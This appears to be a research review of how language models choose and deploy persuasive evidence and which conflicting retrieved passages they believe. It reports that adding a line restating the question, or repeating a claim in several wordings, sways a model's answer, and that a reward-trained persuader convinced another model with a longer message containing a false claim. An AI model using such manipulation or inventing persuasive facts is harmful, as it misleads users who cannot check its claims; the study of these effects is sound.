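# What evidence and arguments language models prefer, and how fluency and apparent expertise make their claims persuasive

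## What does it mean for a model to prefer evidence, and for a claim to persuade?

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer systems that learn from large collections of text to write replies word by word. People ask them to explain a diagnosis or make the case for a policy, and the models often read web pages and documents before they answer. Some researchers study which kinds of evidence and argument models favour, both in the text they write and in the text they read. Others study how much people change their minds after a conversation with a model, and why.

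It is hard to tell why a model's reply persuades someone, because a typical reply combines many factual statements, which may or may not be accurate, with smooth wording and the manner of someone who knows the subject. Readers who are persuaded usually cannot tell which of these convinced them. Different studies also use "prefer" and "persuade" to mean different things.

### Three meanings of "prefer"

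The claim that models prefer statistics to personal stories could mean that they use statistics more often than stories when they argue for something. A researcher can check this by collecting many replies, labeling the kinds of argument in each and counting them. The counts depend a good deal on the prompt, since a request for a persuasive essay will produce different text from a request for a neutral summary.

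Saying that a model prefers one kind of evidence could also be a claim about how it responds to what it reads. To test this, a researcher gives the model a question and two passages that contradict each other, one with a statistic and one with a story, and records which passage the answer follows. The better experiments change one thing at a time. In an invented example, a model follows a passage in 50% of trials when no source is given and in 70% when the same words carry the name of a newspaper, so the name alone raised the rate by 20 percentage points.

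A claim that a model prefers certain evidence could also be about stated preference, in which case the researcher shows the model two arguments and asks which is more convincing.

The three senses of "prefer" need not agree. A model could fill its own essays with statistics, name peer-reviewed research as the most convincing kind of support, and still answer from whichever passage shares the most words with the question. Its essays reflect the texts it learned from and the replies that people rated well during training. Its statement about what is convincing is also generated text, and may not reflect whatever determines its answers. A model's stated preference also need not match what persuades people. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, gave three models from 2023 and 2024 pairs of comments from an online debate forum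 and asked which was more persuasive. The models picked the comment that had changed the original poster's mind 57 to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In all three senses, "prefer" describes a regularity in the model's output and does not imply that the model wants anything.

### Kinds of appeal and kinds of evidence

An appeal is the means of persuasion a message uses. Four kinds recur in this research, and the same case can be made with any of them. For example, a hypothetical campaign could use any of the four to argue for a lower speed limit on a road past a school.

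| Appeal | How it tries to persuade | The case for a lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Reasons from premises to a conclusion | "Cars need more room to stop at higher speed. Children step out without warning. So slower traffic will hit fewer of them." |
| Evidence-based | Cites data, studies or documented facts | "After the next town lowered its limit, collisions near its schools fell from 14 a year to 6." |
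| Credibility | Points to the standing of a speaker, expert or institution | "The county's chief road engineer backs the lower limit, and she has thirty years in the job." |
| Emotional | Arouses a feeling | "Imagine hearing the brakes from your kitchen and not knowing whose child it is." |

Evidence comes in several kinds. The fall from 14 collisions to 6 is a statistic. Evidence from a study would include how researchers obtained such numbers: "Researchers compared forty streets that lowered the limit with forty that did not, and counted fewer injuries on the slower streets." Expert testimony is a specialist's judgement: "A trauma surgeon at the hospital says that speed decides whether a child walks out of her ward." Personal testimony is the speaker's account of their own experience: "I have lived on this road for ten years and I no longer let my son cross it alone." An example is a single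 case: "In March a van hit a cyclist at the crossing."

These categories overlap. The surgeon's remark is both evidence and an appeal to her standing, and the parent's remark appeals to feelings at least as much as to the intellect. A researcher who counts appeals has to decide how to label such sentences, so percentages from two studies with different labelling rules are not directly comparable.

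These labels describe the form of an appeal, not its quality. An evidence-based appeal can be false, and a logical one can rest on a bad premise. The collision figures above, for example, are made up, but a reader couldn't tell that from the wording. The labels also leave out many features of a text. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) divide the features that make a message persuasive into content, structure and style. Appeals and evidence belong mostly to content and smooth wording belongs to style, so a writer can change one while keeping the other fixed. Experiments that try to separate the effects of facts and fluency depend on this.

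### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of work on persuasion by models, Jones and Bergen (2024) define persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which is open about its means and relies on reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which works covertly through weak points in how people decide. The definition does not include a way to measure persuasion.

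Researchers usually measure persuasion with a randomized experiment. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, say on a scale from 0 to 100, and the experimenter randomly assigns them to one of two conversations with a model. The model argues for the statement in the treatment conversation and talks about something unrelated in the control conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again.

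Suppose average agreement in the treated group rises from 50 to 62, and in the control group from 50 to 51. The persuasive effect is the first change minus the second:

(62 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 12 − 1 = 11 points

The subtraction matters because people's answers also change for reasons unrelated to the argument. They reconsider when they see a question a second time, or they guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Random assignment makes these changes likely to be similar in both groups, so the control group's one-point change is an estimate of how much of the treated group's twelve-point change would have happened without the argument.

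What the difference measures depends on the control group. If the control group also hears an argument for the statement, but one without any facts, the difference measures what the facts added rather than persuasion as a whole. An experiment that removes parts one at a time like this is called an ablation.

Any such figure is an average, so 11 points could mean that everyone moved by 11 or that half the group moved by 22 and the rest didn't move. It also measures change in belief, which differs from how persuasive a message seems. Hoang and colleagues measure the two separately, with a rating for how influential a comment appears and a before-and-after score for belief. Nor does the figure reflect Jones and Bergen's distinction, since a sound argument and a fabricated statistic that each shift opinion by 11 points get the same score. People can follow a machine more without benefiting from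 it. Marusich and colleagues found that written explanations made participants more likely to adopt an AI's prediction, right or wrong, with no meaningful change in their accuracy.

### Source credibility

Psychologists were running similar experiments long before chatbots. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, studied how changing only the name attached to an argument alters its effect. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy the audience believes a source to be, whether or not that belief is accurate.

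They gave Yale history students short articles on four disputed questions of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. The text of an article stayed the same while the source named at the end varied. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy. The students gave their opinions five days before reading the articles, right after reading them, and four weeks later.

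Immediately after students read the articles, the net opinion change was 23.0% for those under trusted names and 6.6% for those under distrusted names. Net change is the percentage of shifts towards the article's position minus the percentage of shifts away from it, so these figures are not in the same unit as the 11 points above. The students learned the facts equally well from both, with about 3.4 and 3.3 correct answers out of four. But they judged the reasoning differently. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72% thought its facts justified its conclusion when it appeared under a trusted name, compared with 51% when it appeared under a distrusted one.

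Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, closing the gap between them. This pattern is known as the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people remember what a message said for longer than they continue to associate it with its source.

The study has several limitations. The main analysis rests on 61 students, and the pattern did not hold for one of the four topics, the future of cinemas, where the distrusted gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Expertise and trustworthiness also varied together, since Oppenheimer had more of both than *Pravda*. No group read the articles without a named source, and Hovland and Weiss acknowledge in a footnote that they could show a difference between the sources, but not whether the trusted sources increased belief or the distrusted ones reduced it.

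When a machine gives a fluent, fact-filled answer, the idea predicts that people who distrust machines will learn the facts about as well as people who trust machines, but will accept those facts less readily. It also predicts that their distrust may fade while they still remember the facts. It does not predict how much credibility a machine starts with, which has to be measured.

### Processing fluency

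A reader may also take a cue from the text itself. One such cue is processing fluency, which is how easy the text feels to take in. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a proposed mechanism in which people who cannot tell from memory whether a statement is true take the feeling of ease as a sign that it probably is.

In the classic demonstration, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. The 32 statements appeared in either highly visible colours (blue and red) or moderately visible ones (green, yellow and light blue). Participants judged the moderately visible statements true at the rate expected from guessing, and the highly visible ones true more often than that, even though the colour was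 irrelevant to whether a statement was true. The effect was small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation.

Coloured letters and well-written paragraphs can be easy to read for different reasons. *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, a 2024 paper, separates perceptual fluency, which concerns recognising the stimulus, from conceptual fluency, which concerns its meaning. Model text looks like any other text on a screen, so its fluency must be mainly conceptual. The result for coloured letters may still apply to it, because people seem unable to tell where a feeling of ease comes from. Reber and Unkelbach list coherent text and rhyme, along with colour contrast, as sources of that feeling.

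Treating ease of processing as a sign of truth can be reasonable. Reber and Unkelbach argue that the sign is reliable as long as most of the statements a person meets are true, because repeated exposure makes statements easier to process. People can also unlearn the habit. After a training session in which the easy statements were all false, participants began to judge the hard ones true more often.

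Processing fluency predicts that people will believe a machine's answer somewhat more when it is smoothly worded, whether or not its claims are correct. But adding facts could make the answer less fluent, because a paragraph dense with figures and unfamiliar names is harder to read than a vague one.

### Two routes to persuasion

By the 1970s, research on attitudes had produced many conflicting results. Expert sources made messages more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others and backfired in a few. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) proposed a psychological theory to explain why. Its key term, elaboration, means how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue.

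According to the theory, people want to hold correct opinions but cannot examine every message they receive. Whether they examine a particular one depends on their motivation, such as whether the issue affects them, and their ability, such as whether they know enough and the message is comprehensible. When both are high, persuasion takes the central route, in which the reader weighs the arguments and changes their opinion if the arguments hold up. When either is low, any persuasion takes the peripheral route, in which the reader relies on a cue, such as an attractive or expert source, instead of weighing the arguments. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most real cases lie between them. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) note that the other leading theory of the period, the heuristic-systematic model, also assumes two qualitatively different modes of persuasion.

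Experimenters tell the routes apart by varying argument quality and the source separately. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) did this with undergraduates who received either strong or weak arguments against their own view. *Central and Peripheral Routes* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983), a study of advertising, found that argument quality mattered more to people with a stake in the product, and the endorser more to people without one.

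According to Petty and Cacioppo, opinions changed by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and resist counterargument better than opinions that rest on a cue. A follow-up some weeks later can therefore suggest which route was at work, but not prove it, because a cue repeated often enough can also make an opinion last.

The theory predicts that the effect of the machine's answer depends on the reader. Someone who cares about the question and knows the field should respond to the quality of the facts, while someone who does not care should respond to surface signs, including how expert the answer sounds. A reader who cares a great deal but cannot check a page of unfamiliar statistics also has to rely on surface signs. People who consult a model are probably often in this position.

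Fluency can also play two roles here. It can act as a cue, and it can make a message easier to examine, which should help strong arguments and expose weak ones. The theory's ability to accommodate both roles is a strength, but it is also fair to criticize the theory for being so flexible. Hoang and colleagues call such two-route theories largely descriptive, with little power to predict whether a given message will succeed.

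### Why the number of facts can work by either route

Petty and Cacioppo illustrate the problem with an imaginary cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy the brand under a picture of riders in the mountains. An older smoker who worries about tar reads the reasons as arguments and may find some of them convincing on the merits. A teenager who does not smoke never evaluates them, but may briefly think better of the brand just because there seem to be so many, in which case the whole list acts as a single cue.

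A model's answer containing fifteen factual claims can persuade a reader in two ways. The reader may weigh the claims and find that they support the conclusion, or may notice only that there are many of them and infer that the case must be strong. That inference has some basis, since there is often more to say for a true position than for a false one, but it fails when the source can produce supporting claims at will, whether or not they are true.

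A finding that answers with more facts persuade more people is therefore compatible with both explanations. An experimenter could separate them by holding the number of claims fixed and varying their quality, using readers who can tell good claims from weak ones. If fifteen irrelevant or weak claims move opinion as far as fifteen good ones, readers are using the count as a cue. If the weak claims move opinion less, readers are weighing what they read. False claims make a poorer test than weak ones, because a reader may weigh a false statistic carefully, find that it supports the conclusion, and have no way of knowing that it is false.

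## Which arguments and evidence do models use when they write?

When models answer ordinary questions, they mostly argue by giving reasons, even if nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) counted the persuasive techniques in simulated everyday conversations with five models. In their example, a student tells a model that depression is making it hard to finish assignments. The model replies that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%, and then suggests asking the school for help. Besides the advice the student wanted, the reply contains a statistic and an appeal to how many other people are in the same position.

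### An audit of everyday conversations

Poungpeth and colleagues took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums and rewrote each as a one-sentence question. The forums covered marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. One question was why so many people have become intolerant of gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 answered the questions. A model also wrote the user's side of each conversation, in one of 15 styles such as venting, arguing, correcting the answer or telling an anecdote. Every combination of question, style and model ran with both a neutral instruction and an instruction to persuade, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

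Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each model turn with up to three persuasive techniques from a list of 40 that other researchers had published in 2024. It also labelled 372 human replies, drawn from the most upvoted comments on the original Reddit posts.

Logical appeal was the most common technique, appearing in 68.9% of model turns and 22.6% of human replies. Framing, which presents facts to stress their good or bad side, came second among the models at 34.3%. Reflective thinking, in which the model asks questions that lead the user to reason something out, came third, and encouragement came fourth. All but three of the 7,657 model turns contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of the human replies.

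| Technique | Model rate minus human rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Logical appeal | +46.3 |
| Framing | +29.4 |
| Reflective thinking | +18.6 |
| Evidence-based appeal | +11.2 |
| Alliance building | +9.4 |
| Encouragement | +9.1 |
| Testimony from non-experts | −7.8 |
| Negative emotional appeal | −10.3 |

Models gave explanations much more often than they cited evidence. Data or studies were among the main techniques in fewer than one turn in five, ranking just below encouragement (19.6%). People on Reddit cited evidence even less and relied more than models did on negative emotions and the experience of ordinary people. A few of them also made threats, which no model did.

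This mix varied considerably with the subject of the conversation. Logical appeal appeared in 82.0% of turns on the forum for simple explanations, 78.0% on marketing and 75.9% on politics. On mental health, encouragement rose to 53.1%, and logical appeal must have fallen to about 40% if the four subjects contributed equal numbers of turns. The style of the simulated user mattered less. Models cited evidence more often when users asked for facts (up 11.8 points) and paid more compliments when users told anecdotes (up 16.4 points), but logical appeal ranked first for every style.

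The models also differed. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded the overall rate by 9.2 points for logical appeal and 8.0 for evidence, Qwen3 by 11.1 for appeals to positive emotions and 7.3 for affirming the user, and GPT-5 by 8.3 for framing. Poungpeth and colleagues infer that these differences depend partly on how each developer trains its model, although they did not test any training method. Developers have since released newer models, so these results may be out of date.

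### What an instruction to persuade changed

When instructed to persuade, the models gave more reasons for their own answer. Logical appeal rose to 77.4%, and framing rose by 18.4 points to roughly half of all turns. The models also mostly stopped asking users to think the matter through, with reflective thinking falling by 17.6 points to 3.7%.

This comparison changed more than one thing at a time. The persuasive prompt told the model that it was an expert in simplifying complex information and that its goal was to convince the user that its answer was correct. Open questions do little to serve that goal, and the expert role alone could have encouraged explanation. The coder also named at most three techniques per turn, so a rise in framing left fewer labels for other techniques, which may explain some of the fall in reflective thinking.

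Still, the result affects how to read other research. In most experiments on persuasion by models, researchers tell the model to persuade, so its text probably contains fewer questions and more one-sided framing than people see in ordinary use.

### Measuring the distance from the human mix

To compare each model's whole mix of techniques with the human mix, Poungpeth and colleagues used a statistic called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how far two sets of proportions lie from their average. Suppose there were only two techniques, logic and emotion. A model uses logic 75% of the time and emotion 25%, while people do the reverse, so the average mix is 50% of each. For the model, multiply each proportion by the logarithm of its ratio to the average, and add the results:

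0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.50) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.50) = 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189

The human mix is the mirror image, so it also gives 0.189. The divergence is the mean of the two figures, also 0.189. It would be 0 if the mixes were identical, and 1 if the model used only logic and people used only emotion.

| Model | Divergence from human mix (0 = identical) | Cosine similarity to human mix (1 = same proportions) |
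|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.152 | 0.815 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.165 | 0.822 |
| GPT-5 | 0.191 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.192 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.217 | 0.770 |

Qwen3's mix of techniques is closest to the human mix by this measure, probably because it appeals to feelings more than the other models do. Cosine similarity, a second way to compare the proportions, puts Claude Sonnet 4 slightly ahead of Qwen3. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes last on both measures. The size of the divergence depends on the base of the logarithm, so the order of the models is easier to interpret than the gaps between them. Both measures compare only proportions, so they don't reflect that people used fewer techniques overall.

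### How well the audit's findings hold up

The label "logical appeal" is broad. One worked example in the coder's instructions is an explanation of how nicotine patches ease withdrawal, which counts as a logical appeal because it sets out reasoning step by step. By that standard, it is hard to answer the question about gluten without making a logical appeal. The finding that virtually every model turn contains persuasion therefore reflects the breadth of the categories more than any attempt to influence the user. The results are still informative because they show that models explain at length where people on Reddit tell a story or express anger.

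The labels are also noisy. Two human annotators labelled 53 model replies before a model took over the work. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was .847 when all decisions were counted together but only .597 when each technique counted equally. They evidently agreed on the common techniques and much less on some rare ones. The model's labels then scored 58.3% for precision, which suggests that many of them matched neither annotator's. The rate for logical appeal is probably more reliable than the rates for unusual techniques, but even that rate comes from a single model, which was one of the five under study.

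Poungpeth and colleagues ran the same coder at a different setting for the human replies, and its accuracy score was 73.3%, compared with 98.1% for model replies. If the coder missed more techniques in the human replies, part of the difference between models and people is measurement error.

In these conversations, a model wrote the user's replies, which may be tidier and more patient than those of real people. The neutral prompt also asked each model to continue a transcript with the response that an AI would make. That is close to what a chatbot normally does, but it could lead the model to imitate a typical AI reply. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over directly to real use.

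Length is another problem, because a longer reply has room for more techniques. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) studied a different setting, in which persuaders chatted with people taking a quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 70 words per chat and DeepSeek v3 about 51, while paid human persuaders wrote 14. The audit's limit of three labels per turn reduces the advantage of length but does not remove it, because a long turn is more likely to get all three. The human replies also differed from the models' in that they answered the original post rather than the one-sentence version, and each was a single comment rather than part of a conversation.

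Some of the human replies that contained no technique may have been jokes or one-line remarks. As a rough check, we can exclude all the replies with no technique, which leaves logical appeal in about 36% of the remaining human replies (22.6 / 63.4). That is still half the rate for models, so short or empty comments are unlikely to explain the whole difference in logical appeal.

Poungpeth and colleagues use the two routes of Petty and Cacioppo's theory to interpret their results, placing the models' logic and evidence on the central route and the human appeals mostly on the peripheral one. But the routes describe how a reader processes a message, not what it contains, and a logical argument can persuade through either. The audit had no human readers, so it cannot show which route readers would take or whether they would change their minds. *Spontaneous Persuasion* cautions that a message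 containing a persuasion technique is not necessarily persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people across existing studies, which would be surprising if using more logic were enough to make a message persuasive.

### Arguments written to persuade

Older models that researchers asked to persuade show similar tendencies. Jones and Bergen cite a 2023 experiment by Bai and colleagues in which model-written arguments were more logical and factual than human ones. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compares wording more than types of evidence. It reuses arguments from an experiment by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In that experiment, Claude 3 Opus and human writers argued about 56 claims, including one about whether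 shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and readers found the two sets of arguments about equally persuasive.

The model's arguments were harder to read. They scored 13.26 on a scale that estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, compared with 12.16 for the human arguments. The scale combines sentence length with syllables per word, and the difference is modest, equivalent to about three extra words per sentence. The model's vocabulary was also more varied.

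The model's arguments differed more clearly from the human ones in their moral language. They averaged 12.09 matches with a dictionary of words related to care, fairness, harm and similar concerns, compared with 9.91 for the human arguments. "Suffering" occurred 111 times in the model's text and 9 times in the human text, while "love" was more common in the human text, with 30 occurrences to the model's 9. The balance of positive and negative words was nearly identical, so a simple division between logic and emotion would miss the difference in moral language.

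The statistical tests in this study probably make the differences look more certain than they are, because each argument seems to have entered the analysis three times, once per reader. Every word count that Carrasco-Farré reports in the text is a multiple of three, and the model has 672 entries, three for each of the 56 claims under each of the four prompts. The repetition does not change the averages.

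The four prompts also produced different text. One called for a compelling case, one for logical reasoning and one for the rhetoric of a persuasion expert, while a deceptive prompt allowed the model to invent facts and sources. All four produced more moral language and a more varied vocabulary than the human arguments, but the difference in reading difficulty between model and human text disappeared under the expert prompt. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) also found that models change their language when told to persuade rationally or emotionally, and that emotional prompts can raise the cognitive complexity of the text.

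Because prompts have this much influence, a count of the strategies models use may just reflect their instructions. Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive* that the models in an election campaign experiment by Lin and colleagues most often used civility and evidence, but their prompts had told them to make a respectful case based on arguments.

### Strategies in persuasion games

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, set up persuasion games in which one model tries to change another model's opinion of a claim taken from existing debate collections. The receiving model rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7, read one or three messages from the sending model, and rated the claim again. A model then labelled the three main strategies in each transcript. The most common labels were evidence, credibility and impact (stressing how much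 is at stake), for both small and large sending models.

This appears to conflict with the audit, where reasoning was far more common than evidence, but much of the difference may come from the coding schemes. Cheng and You used eight strategies, including emotion, politeness and scarcity, but none for logical argument, so their coder had to put messages built on reasoning under another heading. The coder also had to name exactly three strategies for every message, even if it relied mainly on one.

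The receiving model may also have prompted the sender to use evidence. It had instructions to end each turn with a question, and in the printed transcripts it repeatedly asks for evidence or data. In one game, DeepSeek-R1 argues that society stigmatises physical violence too heavily compared with other kinds of harm. Its first message mentions studies only in general terms. After the receiver asks for specific statistics, the next message gives sentencing figures, a dated university study, and a percentage for landlords who face no penalty. The label "evidence" applies to all of this whether or not the study exists.

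The most common strategies also do not explain why some senders were more persuasive than others. Senders of every size used mostly evidence, credibility and impact, but over three rounds DeepSeek-R1 raised the receiver's support by an average of 1.27 points and Qwen2.5-7B by only 0.23. Either the better senders used the same strategies more skilfully, or the labels are too coarse to show what they did differently.

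Cheng and You also trained a small Llama model by rewarding it when the receiver moved towards its position. In one example, about whether ice melts when heated, the untrained model makes general remarks about thermodynamics and the receiver stays neutral. The trained model writes a much longer message that discusses a melting temperature, hydrogen bonds and the effects of salt and pressure, and the receiver begins to lean towards agreement. The longer message also wrongly states that the melting point rises as the ice gets warmer.

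### Evidence and style in counter-arguments

A text with more evidence may have less room to engage the reader. Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024), in *Auditing Counterfire*, looked for this trade-off in 32,000 machine-written replies to political posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models of that period a post and relevant passages from news sites and Wikipedia. The prompts asked for a plain counter-argument, one that reported facts and cited evidence, or one that asked the reader questions.

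Verma and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's arguments lost specific content when the prompt asked for a particular style, either reporting facts or asking questions. Their main measure is word overlap with a human counter-argument to the same Reddit post, which fell from 0.33 for plain replies to 0.17 for both styles. This only weakly supports a trade-off between evidence and style, because the overlap fell just as far when the prompt asked for facts, and a reply can be full of specific evidence while sharing few words with one person's counter-argument. A separate automatic score for supporting evidence, which was 0.99 for replies that reported facts and 0.62 for replies that asked questions, fits the idea better.

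The researchers asked 1,879 respondents to rank replies by preference and collected 10,000 rankings, in which lower numbers are better. Counter-arguments that reported facts averaged 2.19 when humans wrote them and 2.56 when GPT-3.5 did. Those that engaged the reader with questions averaged 2.24 for humans and 2.93 for GPT-3.5.

Verma and colleagues conclude that people preferred counter-arguments that engage the reader to ones based on evidence. Their printed averages show the opposite, with the evidence-based version slightly ahead among the human counter-arguments and clearly ahead among GPT-3.5's. The averages do support their other conclusion, that people preferred the human counter-arguments in both styles. That result applies to a model several generations old, and the rankings measure which counter-arguments people preferred, not whether they changed their beliefs.

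## Which passages do models believe when texts conflict?

The web pages that a chatbot reads before it answers often disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites an estimate that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of general questions, even when the question is unambiguous. A model that has to answer yes or no must then choose some pages over others. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) investigates which features of a page determine that choice.

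### How the win rate works

Wan and colleagues used GPT-4 to write yes-or-no questions that people dispute, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on each side and kept a page only if two models agreed on which answer it supported. From each page they took only the passage most relevant to the question, about 365 words on average. One aspartame passage reports a study that found a 13% higher risk of cancer among people who consume a lot of artificial sweetener. A passage on the other side quotes an industry association accusing the World Health Organization's cancer agency of relying on discredited research.

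In each trial, the model reads one passage from each side and answers "Yes" or "No" using only those two texts. The researchers then swap the passages and ask again, because their order can bias the answer. A passage's win rate is the share of trials in which the model's answer agrees with it.

Suppose a passage that links aspartame to cancer meets five passages that deny the link, which makes ten trials with both orders. The model answers "Yes" in four of the five trials where the passage comes first and in three of the five where it comes second:

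(4 + 3) / 10 = 70%

If the model always followed whichever passage came first, it would answer "Yes" five times in one order and never in the other, so every passage would score 50% regardless of its content.

A win rate measures how often the model sided with a passage, whether or not the passage was right. Some of the disputes have no single right answer. For example, one passage on whether coral snakes live in Africa describes the Old World species, which do, and another lists places in the southern United States.

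### Relevance counted for more than references

Passages closer in meaning to the question had higher win rates in four of the five models that Wan and colleagues tested. GPT-4 was the exception, but its analysis included only 38 passages, too few to conclude much. Reading difficulty and range of vocabulary made no difference in any model.

The researchers then edited the passages, mostly with the help of Claude Instant, and compared each edit with a meaningless one that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening line that repeated the question and said the text was about it raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more technical, confident or objective did not help, and some of these changes lowered the win rate. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge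 credibility.

The evidence about relevance is strong, because a line that repeats the question adds no support for either answer. The evidence about style is weaker. To test whether more information helps, the researchers asked for six sentences *unrelated* to the question, so the result does not rule out that more evidence on the question would help. Rewriting a text to sound objective could also change its claims. In one example, the claim that a landline is "probably more secure" than a cell phone became the claim that landlines "may offer more secure communication". A model could favour the original because it supports the answer more firmly. The comparison with people is also indirect, since it relies on earlier studies of how people judge websites.

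Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate the credibility of each passage from one to five, and the ratings had little relation to the win rates. The models' stated preferences therefore differed from their behaviour here, although the two tasks measure slightly different things. A model could reasonably rate a page as credible but answer from another page that addresses the question more directly.

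### Recent evidence and strong evidence

The models in that study date from 2023 and have long been superseded. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tests a related question with artificial cases in which a written summary, a set of numbers and the output of an outside tool support incompatible conclusions. The models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about which source was reliable. The tool's forecasts could also have a disproportionate influence, even when direct evidence in the text contradicted them.

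These results fit the earlier finding that signs of reliability have less effect than a careful reader might expect. Dates changed the answers, so relevance is not the only thing that matters. Wan and colleagues could not have found this because they did not include publication dates with their passages. They also left out web addresses, so their study cannot show how identifying a claim's publisher affects a model's answers.

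Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, studied the strength of evidence using Bayesian epistemology, a theory that treats a belief as a probability. In this theory, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if it makes H more probable:

P(H | E) > P(H)

Stronger evidence should raise a model's confidence in an answer more than weaker evidence does. To test whether it does, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with a piece of model-written evidence that contained the correct answer. They used a stronger and a weaker version of each kind of evidence, and asked the models to state their confidence.

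| Stronger version | Weaker version | Stated confidence with the stronger version | Accuracy with the stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent findings | Older findings | Higher | Higher |
| Controlled experiment | A witness's observation | Higher | Higher |
| Authoritative source | Anonymous post or individual | Higher | Lower |
| Specific detail | General remarks | Higher | Lower |

The models became more confident and less accurate when given an authoritative source or more detail. This result depends partly on how the researchers measured confidence. When they measured it by the agreement among several answers to the same question, most kinds of stronger evidence improved accuracy, but extra detail still did not.

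Kim and colleagues suggest that too much detail makes the right answer harder to pick out. This is plausible, because every version contained the answer and the model mainly had to find it. But the model never had to choose between a strong passage and a weak one, which limits what the experiment can show about conflicts. It is also unclear whether the gain from recent findings reflects good judgement, since an old experiment may be as good as a new one for a settled fact in a science textbook.

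Another part of the study mixed true and false statements. On 200 science questions, GPT-4o answered 73% correctly without any evidence and 91.5% with the supporting text from the dataset. When the researchers added contradictory sentences, half as many as the true ones, accuracy barely changed, at 90.5%. When they replaced all the true sentences with conflicting ones, accuracy fell to 67.5%, but the model's average stated confidence was still 87.5%. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards statements that match what the model learned in training.

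### When a passage contradicts what the model has learned

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured this prior knowledge before they tried to contradict it. They asked a model each question in seven different wordings, with no passage to read, and grouped the answers that agreed. If Nᵢ is the number of answers in group i, the strength of the model's memory is

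S = Σ (Nᵢ / 7) × ln(Nᵢ / 7)

Seven matching answers give 0, which is the highest possible score, and seven different answers give about −1.95. If six answers agree and one differs, the score is

(6/7) × ln(6/7) + (1/7) × ln(1/7) = −0.132 − 0.278 = −0.410

Li and colleagues call a memory strong when it scores −0.25 or higher, which in practice means the model gave the same answer all seven times.

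They then gave the model a short passage with a different answer. In their example, the model answers that season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, and the passage gives 15. The model could choose its earlier answer, the passage's answer or "uncertain". Models with a stronger memory of a fact kept their earlier answer more often. After reading one contradicting sentence, GPT-4 kept its answer on 50% of questions about widely known subjects, but on only 13% of questions in a set that included many obscure subjects.

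The form of the evidence also made a large difference. The table shows how often models chose the passage's answer on the widely known subjects.

| Model | One sentence | Same sentence three times | Claim in three wordings | Three sentences with added detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.0% | 80.9% | 87.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.4% | 88.2% | 93.1% | 71.3% |
| ChatGPT | 75.2% | 72.8% | 86.8% | 84.2% |
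| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.9% | 76.1% | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.9% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% |

The last column is based on slightly fewer questions. Saying the same thing in three ways worked better than repeating one sentence, and for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 both methods worked much better than adding detail. Neither form of repetition adds evidence. The extra details add little, since the title and release date of a first episode don't indicate how many episodes followed, but they make a passage look better informed. If these models had used apparent knowledge as a cue, adding detail should have worked better than it did.

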